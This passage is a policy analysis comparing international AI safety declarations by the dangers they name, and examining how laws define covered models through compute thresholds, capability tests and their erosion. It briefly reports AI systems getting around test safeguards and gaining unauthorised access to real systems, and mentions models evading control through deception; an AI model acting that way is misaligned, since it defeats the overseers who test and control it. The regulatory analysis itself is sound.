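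The ministers' wording is narrower than Bletchley's in places. It omits cyberattacks, and the phrase "non-state actors" excludes a government that uses a model to build a weapon. But the statement opens by calling for protection against "the full spectrum of AI risks", including those from models that nobody has designed yet. The broad opening and the narrow list can coexist in a declaration because neither creates a duty, but in a treaty lawyers would have to decide which of them governs.

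The ministers also planned to work out thresholds at which risks become severe, in time for the following summit in France. More than two years later, leaders still referred to "capability thresholds" in another declaration without saying what they were.

The third Seoul text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out promises made by companies. The UK government, which published it, announced that 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China, had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. More organisations had joined by February 2025. The commitments refer to "severe risks" in general and let each company set its own thresholds. This wording can cover any severe risk, but a company that overlooks one does not break its commitments.

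### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, shifts the focus to other priorities, including wider access, the future of work, energy use and avoiding market concentration. It applies only to civilian uses of AI. It mentions risks to the integrity of information but does not name biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. According to the EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, fifty-eight countries signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

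A year later, the United States, China and 84 other countries signed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and pointed to several voluntary initiatives. AFP reported in *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* that critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public.

A text can have many signatories and still name particular dangers. The Seoul leaders' declaration had only eleven signatories and named no danger, while the ministers' statement had 28 and named several. It has become rare, however, for both the United States and China to back a text that names particular dangers.

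### The texts of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by Stubb's office. It opens with recent events rather than a list of dangers, saying that capable AI systems had got around the safeguards on tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Heads of state, prime ministers or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The American, Chinese, British and French governments did not, though the statement remains open for others to join.

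The only danger it describes in detail is AI systems gaining unauthorized access. Otherwise it refers to "serious risks" and "emerging risks", which could include anything. But it also calls for UN member states to explore a new institution that would convene them "when capability thresholds are crossed". Somebody would have to decide which capabilities to measure, and that choice would again produce a list of dangers. For example, a threshold for skill in virology would bring states together over a bioweapons risk but not over price-fixing agents.

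The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. Governments, researchers and companies promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a "particular focus" on two groups of dangers. One is dangerous misuse, "including in the cyber and CBRN domains". The other is risks from growing autonomy or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), "including loss of control". The examples after "including" do not limit either group, and "particular focus" gives the two groups priority without excluding other dangers.

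This declaration would probably deal with the price-fixing agents better than any of the others. Because the agents act without instructions from anyone, they could count as a risk from "growing autonomy" even if their owners can switch them off at any time. Under the Seoul ministers' wording, a tester would have to show that the agents were evading oversight, which they might not be doing.

The declaration's clause on sharing information instead lists "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other signs that serious harm may be coming. It does not mention CBRN, so a company that discovered its model had helped someone with a nerve agent would have to rely on the second, more general category.

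The Dutch government's page lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Macron gave higher figures two weeks later, so others had presumably joined by then.

The Bridgetown Call to Action, from the summit of 23 November, deals more with capacity than with dangers. Participants urged investment in poorer countries and supported an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, according to Xinhua. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, more than 250 people from governments, companies, safety bodies, universities and civil society attended. The Call was issued in the summit's name, so it does not show which governments would accept its wording in a treaty.

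### What has lasted since 2023

The table compares the texts that name particular dangers. "No" means that the text does not name the danger, though its general wording might still cover it. The table omits the Seoul leaders' declaration and the company commitments because they name no particular dangers. It also omits the New Delhi declaration and the Bridgetown Call because news accounts describe their general aims but don't list any dangers they name.

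| Text | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation or disinformation | Bias | Jobs | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Mandatory, as CBRN | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Example to consider | No | Example to consider |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Biotechnology" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a general concern | No | No |
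| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, as a general concern |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | Yes, by AI systems themselves | Yes | No | No | No | No |
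| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Yes, as CBRN | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Loss of control appears in every text except the 2025 Paris statement. Weapons and cyberattacks are each missing from that statement and one other text, but they always reappear in later ones. These three dangers recur most consistently, so a treaty negotiated in 2027 would very likely name them.

Manipulation is one of the EU's four mandatory risks and has a section in both editions of the scientific report. Bletchley mentioned disinformation, but neither of the declarations from autumn 2026 in the table refers to manipulation. In the Seoul ministers' statement, "manipulation" means a model manipulating its overseers. If the Paris wording became the basis for a treaty, the EU would have to argue for adding a danger that its own companies must already assess.

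Some of the changes reflect the host government's priorities. Britain wanted a summit about frontier AI, and France in 2025 wanted one about jobs, access and energy. But France was also behind the Paris Declaration of 2026, which shares almost no dangers with the statement from 21 months earlier. The break-ins mentioned in the Call for Control probably explain more of that shift than French preferences do. This is mildly reassuring about declarations, because governments changed their wording when events gave them a reason, and they could write a new text without needing anyone's permission to amend the old one.

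It is less clear why radiological and nuclear weapons were included. The Bletchley declaration referred to biotechnology, and the Seoul ministers to chemical and biological weapons. By November 2026 the Paris signatories were using the acronym CBRN, which adds radiological and nuclear weapons, as the EU's Code of Practice already did. The scientific report has no section on either of these. Officials may simply have picked up an acronym that their defence ministries already used. Naming these weapons in a declaration creates no extra work, but a treaty with testing duties would require someone to build nuclear and radiological tests, whether or not that was the best use of the testers' time.

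Only the scientific report names unreliable systems and threats to human autonomy as dangers. Bengio and colleagues describe harm that both are already causing, though on a small scale in the case of autonomy. Diplomats may have left them out because they think consumer law or education policy can deal with them, and perhaps partly because neither looks much like a weapon or a runaway machine.

### Agreement or copying?

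Many texts name the same three dangers, but some of this apparent consensus comes from copying. The Bletchley Declaration warns of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the same 14 words open the list of borrowed examples in Recital 110 of the AI Act. Legislators were finishing the Act in the months after the summit and evidently took the phrase from the declaration.

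The phrase then gained influence by appearing in two places. The EU Code's drafters looked to international frameworks, including the interim scientific report, when they chose its mandatory risks. The Bletchley governments had asked for that report, and its 2026 edition quotes Bletchley's sentence about "particular safety risks" at the frontier to explain why its scope was narrowed. Drafters who check a list of risks against these texts are therefore not using fully independent sources.

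Some of the same people worked on both the scientific report and the Code. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-wrote the Code's safety chapter. This overlap is not surprising or improper, because expertise in the field is scarce, but it means that the two documents are not independent judgements about which dangers matter most.

Diplomats also cannot treat the report's categories as agreed by governments. According to Bengio and colleagues, the 29 countries that nominated members to its advisory panel did not negotiate the text. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government. The United States had a member on the 2025 panel but is not on the 2026 list, while China is on both.

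The copying may well be harmless. Diplomats reuse agreed language because it saves time and each government has already cleared it. They can change wording they think is wrong, as when the Seoul ministers added self-copying models and the Paris signatories added autonomy. The report also provides independent evidence about the dangers it covers. For example, several companies tested their own models and could not rule out that the models would help novices with biological weapons.

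That evidence shows that the named dangers belong on the list, but it cannot show that the list is complete, because the writers chose what to investigate partly based on what earlier texts had named. A government proposing a treaty limited to CBRN, cyber and loss of control could cite strong evidence for including each of the three, but hardly any for leaving out everything else.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, also agree on less than the table suggests. The Bletchley Declaration is the only text in the table that both signed, so their shared list consists of intentional misuse, problems of control, and a few domains introduced by "such as". They signed it in 2023, and the American administration has changed since.

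Summits now borrow from earlier documents faster than before. The Paris Declaration cites the Call for Control, then seven weeks old, as part of its groundwork. Two weeks later, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded the Call, as Telecompaper reported in *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. At the summit, Guterres asked countries to adopt common terms and comparable tests for emerging risks. Common terms could let testers in Nairobi and London compare results, but if the terms leave out a danger, both testers are likely to miss it.

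## How do laws and declarations define the models they cover?

Governments that warn of the same dangers have not agreed on how to define the models that pose them. Drafters have used four kinds of test, based on how a model compares with the best of its day, what it can do, how much computation went into training it, and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent definition even of the word "model".

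### Comparison with the best models of the day

The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The commitments companies made at Seoul use almost the same words but leave out "today's". A lawyer could read "today's" as fixing the comparison at November 2023, in which case many newer models would now qualify. Under the Seoul wording, the threshold rises as better models appear.

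The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition and uses a similar one, which covers models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

Suppose a company releases the world's best model in January 2027, and a rival releases a better one in June. Under the Forum's definition, the first model remains a frontier model until June 2028, when the rival's model has been in wide use for a year. Its status then changes without an amendment, which is a great advantage in a treaty that is hard to amend.

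But if the first model could help a novice grow a pathogen in May 2028, it can still do so in July, perhaps at a lower price. A treaty that covered only frontier models would no longer require the developer to test it. This might be acceptable for some dangers. An older model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less of a threat once defenders have used better models to find and repair the same flaws. But a better model does not make an older model's advice on growing pathogens less useful.

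The number of models that qualify also depends on the pace of progress. When progress is slow, this year's best model is close to last year's, so few models surpass last year's best, whereas many do when progress is fast. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that any definition based on time has this weakness, and recommend that rulemakers who use one keep the ability to change it.

*Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) draws a parallel with how the US Food and Drug Administration approves generic drugs, by checking how closely they resemble drugs it has already approved. The comparison is useful, but it makes defining frontier models look easier than it is. The best AI model, unlike an approved drug, may change several times a year, and officials would first have to agree on which benchmarks determine which model is best.

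### What the model can do

A definition can instead name an ability and cover every model that has it. The clearest example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to have broad uses and at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers set during training. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

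The order gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barriers to CBRN weapons for non-experts, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The familiar risk categories were therefore part of the model's definition, though the words "such as" kept the list open. If a treaty copied this definition but closed the list, it would not cover a model whose only dangerous ability was missing from the list, such as fixing prices, and testers would have no right of access to that model.

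A definition based on what a model can do still covers that model after a better one appears. Developers also could not escape the American order by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, since the definition applied regardless of such safeguards. The drawback is that someone has to find out what the model can do, which normally requires a finished model and skilled testers. If a team fails to get dangerous help from a model, the reason may be poor prompting rather than a lack of capability.

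The EU also has a capability test, which partly depends on how a model compares with others. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as a model "with systemic risk" if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, which *Article 3* defines relative to the most advanced models. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission explained that it expects this level of capability to change over time.

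### Computation used in training

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in a format computers use for decimals. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The American order used 10²⁶ as an interim test for reporting until the Commerce Department could write a more detailed one. Current frontier AI laws in California and New York also use 10²⁶.

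For a standard "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the Commission's guidelines give a simple estimate:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token (a word or part of a word). Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the model takes roughly four more.

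A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is over the European threshold but only about an eighth of the American one.

A second method estimates the computation used in training from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second. If 10,000 of them ran at half that speed, they would finish training the example model in about four weeks. An inspector who doubted the developer's figure could compare the two estimates, since the one based on electricity and chip records should roughly match the one based on the size of the model and its data.

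Deciding which computation to count is harder. *Recital 111* of the Act includes all computation intended to improve the model before its release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 artificial examples and keeps the best ten, the European Commission counts the computation used for all 100, unless the data are public. It does not count safety testing, failed experiments, or the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the developer uses to teach a smaller one, a method called distillation. A distilled model can therefore have abilities that took far more computation to produce than its official total includes.

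The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent. The example model's true total could therefore be from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁵, so the model might be below the threshold. A company that estimated 0.95 × 10²⁵ in good faith might also be above the threshold without knowing it.

The greatest advantage of this kind of test is that a developer can make the estimate before training begins. Its weakness, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, is that computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. These proxies can give different results. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the frontier models of March 2025. It has about 32 billion parameters, so by the formula it would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. None of the Commission's worked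 examples used more than 36 trillion. QwQ-32B was probably a frontier model relative to its rivals but below the European threshold.

A definition tied to the frontier stops covering older models as newer ones surpass them. California's legislators tried to avoid this in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The version that the state senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. Because the comparison was tied to a fixed year, older models would have stayed covered, and new models that reached the same level with less computation would have been covered too.

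The May version of the bill covered models that met either a computation threshold or a performance test, so it would have included strong models trained with little computation. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped the performance test and covered only models that exceeded the computation threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have excluded large models as cheaper computing brought their training costs below that amount. A state agency could have changed the computation threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

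### Breadth of tasks

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can handle a wide range of tasks, and can be built into other developers' products. It sets no numerical threshold. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, including its basic duties on documentation and copyright, applies to models that meet this definition. The stricter duties on systemic risk apply only to the most advanced of them.

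The European Commission considered it impractical to list the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to perform, so its July 2025 guidelines use a rule of thumb. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model qualifies even if its training compute was below the threshold.

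In one of the Commission's anonymous examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just under the threshold. In another, a model with only 600 million parameters meets the criterion because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The Commission's draft of April 2025 set the threshold at about 10²² FLOP, judging by a calculation in *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an explainer on a website about the Act. The Commission raised it roughly tenfold within three months, after deciding that some of the draft's examples were unrepresentative because they were academic research models. It could do this easily because the guidelines are not law. They show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

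A breadth test excludes narrow models, including dangerous ones. A model trained only on genetic sequences generates no text or images, so it would normally fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, even if it could help someone design a virus. The American order addressed this with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Bletchley Declaration also covers narrow AI with harmful capabilities, but the Seoul companies' definition does not.

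### Who can apply each test, and when

| Test | Who can apply it | When in a model's life | What checking costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the best models | Anyone who can use the models, once there are agreed benchmarks | After training, and again when better models appear | Modest for one model, but someone has to keep testing all its rivals |
| Capability | Skilled testers with good access to the model | Mostly after training, though developers can make forecasts | High, especially for dangerous abilities that need specialists |
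| Computation | The developer, or an inspector with its records | Before training starts, with corrections later | Low, if the records are honest |
| Breadth of tasks | A regulator or lawyer who knows what the model is for | Often at the planning stage | Low in clear cases; disputes need wide testing |

Training computation is the only criterion that can show fairly reliably, before a model exists, whether a definition will cover it. An agreement that required states to supervise or stop training runs would therefore have to rely heavily on computation. An agreement about what companies may release could instead use capability tests run once the model exists.

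### How the EU combines the tests

Suppose a European company plans the 200-billion-parameter model from the example and calculates, before training begins, that it will take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

In the same notification, the company can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks, for example because its actual or forecast benchmark scores fall well short of those of the best models. The European Commission places the burden of proof on the company and will not accept safeguards as an argument, because the law already requires them for models in this class. The duties continue to apply while the company waits for an answer. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the company must notify again if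 the facts change substantially.

If the total were only 0.9 × 10²⁵, there would be no presumption. The Commission could still designate the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, sets out seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
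- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date.

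Designation might cover the price-fixing purchasing agents even if they run on a small, cheap model. If 10,000 European shops and wholesalers had registered to use the model, the Commission could argue that its impact matched that of the most advanced models. But the provider would then have to assess only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and it could reply that a small model has none. The AI Office might therefore supervise the model but be unable to require an assessment of the price-fixing risk.

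The moving standard for "most advanced" raises a similar difficulty. A company whose model is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold gets its chance to contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, and the Act provides for later reassessment only of designated models. So an older model seems to stay in the class when better ones appear. But a company that trains a model in 2029 with the same abilities as the best model of 2026 could argue that these abilities no longer match the most advanced models. If the Commission agreed, the two companies would have different duties for equally dangerous models.

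The Commission treats everything a company does to its model after the start of the main training run as part of one life cycle. Computation used for updates therefore adds to the model's total, and a model could cross the threshold after its release. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a different company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

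### A draft treaty with numbers in its articles

The AI Act sets its main threshold in its articles, but the Commission can amend that threshold without new legislation. Some treaty proposals also put numbers in their main text. The most detailed example is an annotated draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

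Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the drafters use a presumption, as the EU does. A developer that breaks the training limits in Article IV without permission from the treaty's new international agency is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Unlike the AI Act, the treaty's definition does not give developers a right to rebut the presumption.

*Article II* then defines hardware that inspectors can count without access to a model. A "covered chip cluster" is any connected set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. "Advanced" chips are those made with a manufacturing process of 28 nanometres or finer. At half of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five months to perform 10²³ operations and about 40 years to perform 10²⁵. The drafters would thus regulate hardware far too small to train a model above the European threshold in any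 reasonable time.

The draft counts FLOP as either the total number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer could not reduce the total by switching formats. It also regulates "post-training", which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty, so an older model would not be exempt merely because of when it was first trained.

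A note to the draft describes the 16-chip limit as twice the level that the book calls clearly safe, and as probably still safe "for some time yet". Other articles cover how to revise the limits, so the drafters evidently expected the number to become outdated. It would probably have to fall, because developers can do more with the same 16 chips as training methods improve. Each reduction would extend the treaty to machines that had been bought legally, and their owners would have a reason to oppose the change.

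## Do those definitions still pick out the models that matter?

Like the 16-chip limit, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which dates from 2023, is bound to age. GPT-4, the leading model of that year, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list by the research group Epoch AI, so the threshold was just below the frontier. Developers have since learned to produce the same abilities with less computation, so a model with GPT-4's abilities can now fall below the threshold. They also use far more computation to train their largest models, so many more models now exceed it.

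### Less computation for the same abilities

If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, an ability that once took *C* FLOP will, after *t* years, take only:

C / gᵗ

If training efficiency triples each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023 would take 10²⁵ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, in late 2026. A developer who once needed 10,000 H100 chips running at half their top speed for 23 days could now do the job in the same time with 370.

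Researchers disagree widely about the yearly gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a margin of error from less than 2 to more than 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6-fold and a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about 10-fold, and he thinks anything from 2 to 50 is plausible.

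*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research organisation MIRI, gives the highest estimate, about 60-fold a year. MIRI tracked the models that had reached each level of capability with the least training computation so far. This is the right measure for a training-computation threshold, because the threshold fails if even one model below it has a dangerous ability. But the 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

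| Source | Gain per year | Computation needed after three years for what once took 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7-fold | 5.1 × 10²³ | 28 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²² | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |

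The 60-fold rate in the last row is hard to believe over three years. It implies that a single H100 could now reproduce, in about a day, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023, and nobody is known to have done anything like that. The rate may have held for a short time or for some abilities.

Ho himself calls the evidence shoddy. Many developers do not disclose how much computation they use, and some tune their models for the benchmarks used to measure progress. Comparing individual models is simpler and needs little statistics. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did years earlier, but it does much better on a standard test of knowledge. Ho calculates from this and similar models that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

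A more serious objection is that the formula treats efficiency as improving steadily over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: a switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from larger training runs, in which case the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls more slowly than the formula predicts.

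Ho takes this seriously but is not fully convinced. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extends their results to runs 100,000 times larger. It also leaves out improvements in training data, which Ho thinks explain much of the recent progress. By most of these estimates, a threefold yearly gain is cautious. Even at that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take 10²³ by early 2028. The Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as its rule of thumb for calling a model general-purpose at all.

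### More models above the threshold

Bengio and colleagues report that developers of the largest models have used about five times as much training computation each year as the year before. Over three years that is a 125-fold increase, so a threshold set at the size of the largest training run would end up at less than 1 per cent of the new largest run.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 22 more that might have. The 33 came from only 12 companies, which fits the EU Code drafters' assumption that 5 to 15 companies would have the stricter duties. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

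A higher threshold would help only for a while. Epoch AI gave numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models, and only two of those, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, were above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the EU had moved to 10²⁶ at that point, between two and ten of the 33 would have remained, depending on how much compute the eight models without estimates had used. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 between its low and high scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. The two counts use somewhat different rules for including models, but even with a tenfold higher threshold, the number of models above it would apparently have returned to about 30 in less than two years.

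Raising the threshold also excludes a larger number of capable models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a threshold must come down once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to supervise the few best models, 10²⁵ FLOP is too low, and the models below it do not matter. If the purpose is to find every model that can help a novice grow a pathogen, it may be right to cover the many models above the threshold, because a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2023. The concern is then the models below the threshold, which the definition misses.

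Suppose the first model able to give a novice such help took 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. At a threefold gain per year, a developer could reproduce the ability with 10²⁵ FLOP by the summer of 2027, and at a tenfold gain by the summer of 2026. Moving the threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt that second model from the start.

### Ability that the training total does not show

A developer can also leave a model unchanged and use more computation each time someone runs it. The model might reason at length before answering, or attempt a problem 100 times and submit the best attempt. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more computation to answer. Only the first model would exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari found that neither the AI Act's threshold, nor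 the revoked American order's, nor Britain's voluntary approach accounts for computation during use.

This makes every answer more expensive, which is an obstacle for a company with millions of customers but much less of one for a criminal who needs one working attack on a hospital's network. The obstacle is also shrinking. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

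Computation during use also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's figures. When a company discloses nothing, Epoch AI estimates training computation from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI does not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also reflect the computation they use while answering.

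Distillation, teaching a smaller model from a larger one's outputs, also lowers the total. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes small multilingual models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the original Apertus model. They performed competitively with similarly sized models trained with up to ten times more computation. An older example in Ho's article is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the computation. These are small models, so they do not prove that a company could distil a frontier model with a similar reduction in computation.

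Someone must also have trained the stronger model first, and that model may well be above the threshold. A regulator could require its developer to stop others from copying its abilities. But the maker of the smaller model would have no testing duties, because the Commission does not count the stronger model's training. If the stronger model's developer were in a country outside the treaty, nobody would have testing duties.

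Ansari lists other routes, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune an existing model (train it further on a narrower set of examples), reuse parts of existing models, or enlarge a trained model and continue training it. In each case the developer starts with abilities that someone else paid to develop. If one company releases a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 0.2 × 10²⁵, the total is above the European threshold. But the addition is less than a third of the original, so the second company would not normally become responsible as a provider. The finished model could reach customers without anyone having to assess its systemic risks.

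### Dangers outside the single large model

Epoch AI also looked for models above 10²⁵ FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing, and found none that developers had disclosed. As far as is publicly known, the European threshold therefore covers no specialised biological models. President Biden's lower threshold for such models is no longer in force.

A company can also turn a modest model into a powerful system by connecting it to tools, giving it a memory, and letting it work through a task in repeated steps. Ansari argues that the system's ability lies as much in this "scaffolding" as in the model. With the right scaffolding, an ordinary model that can write short programs might search thousands of machines for a flaw, test an attack on each, and learn from the failures. Scaffolding does not change the total computing used to train the model, so a threshold based on that total does not reflect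 the added ability.

Teams of agents are even harder to fit into a definition of a model. If the purchasing agents that fix food prices run on one small model, its training compute is the same whether one shop uses it or 10,000 do. If they run on models from several companies, a tester could examine each model separately and find nothing wrong, because the price-fixing appears only when the agents deal with each other.

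Companies may also use their most advanced models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. Their researchers could use such a model to design its successor, and an agreement covering only models on the market would have no effect until the successor was on sale. Ansari cites legal analysis that the AI Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how to supervise that use in practice. A computation threshold is better here than most alternatives because it can trigger a requirement to notify regulators before the developer has a product to sell.

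### The EU's attempt to update its number

The Commission has been studying the problem since 2024. Outside experts worked from September 2024 to June 2025 on ways to decide which models pose systemic risks, according to the Commission's in-house research centre (JRC, 2025). The centre published six reports, including one on computation thresholds.

In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Epoch AI's list shows France's stake in the change. It puts Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the current threshold but well below 10²⁶. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a procedure for companies to rebut the classification.

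The Commission planned to brief member states at an EU AI Board meeting on 18 September. It could change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary law, and did not want to tie the change to the broader simplification of EU digital rules.

In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, presumably those it uses to designate models below the threshold. If so, it planned to review the threshold while putting off work on the criteria that could make up for the threshold's gaps.

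Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi called the issue an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and stay predictable for companies.

The Digital Omnibus of May 2026 left the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the number from 2023, and the Commission began enforcing the rules with it in August. Ansari still listed that threshold as in force in September, and there is no sign that the Commission had changed it by early December.

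The Commission also does not appear to have designated any model based on capability alone. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list does not seem to be public yet, so outsiders cannot easily tell which models the Commission considers covered.

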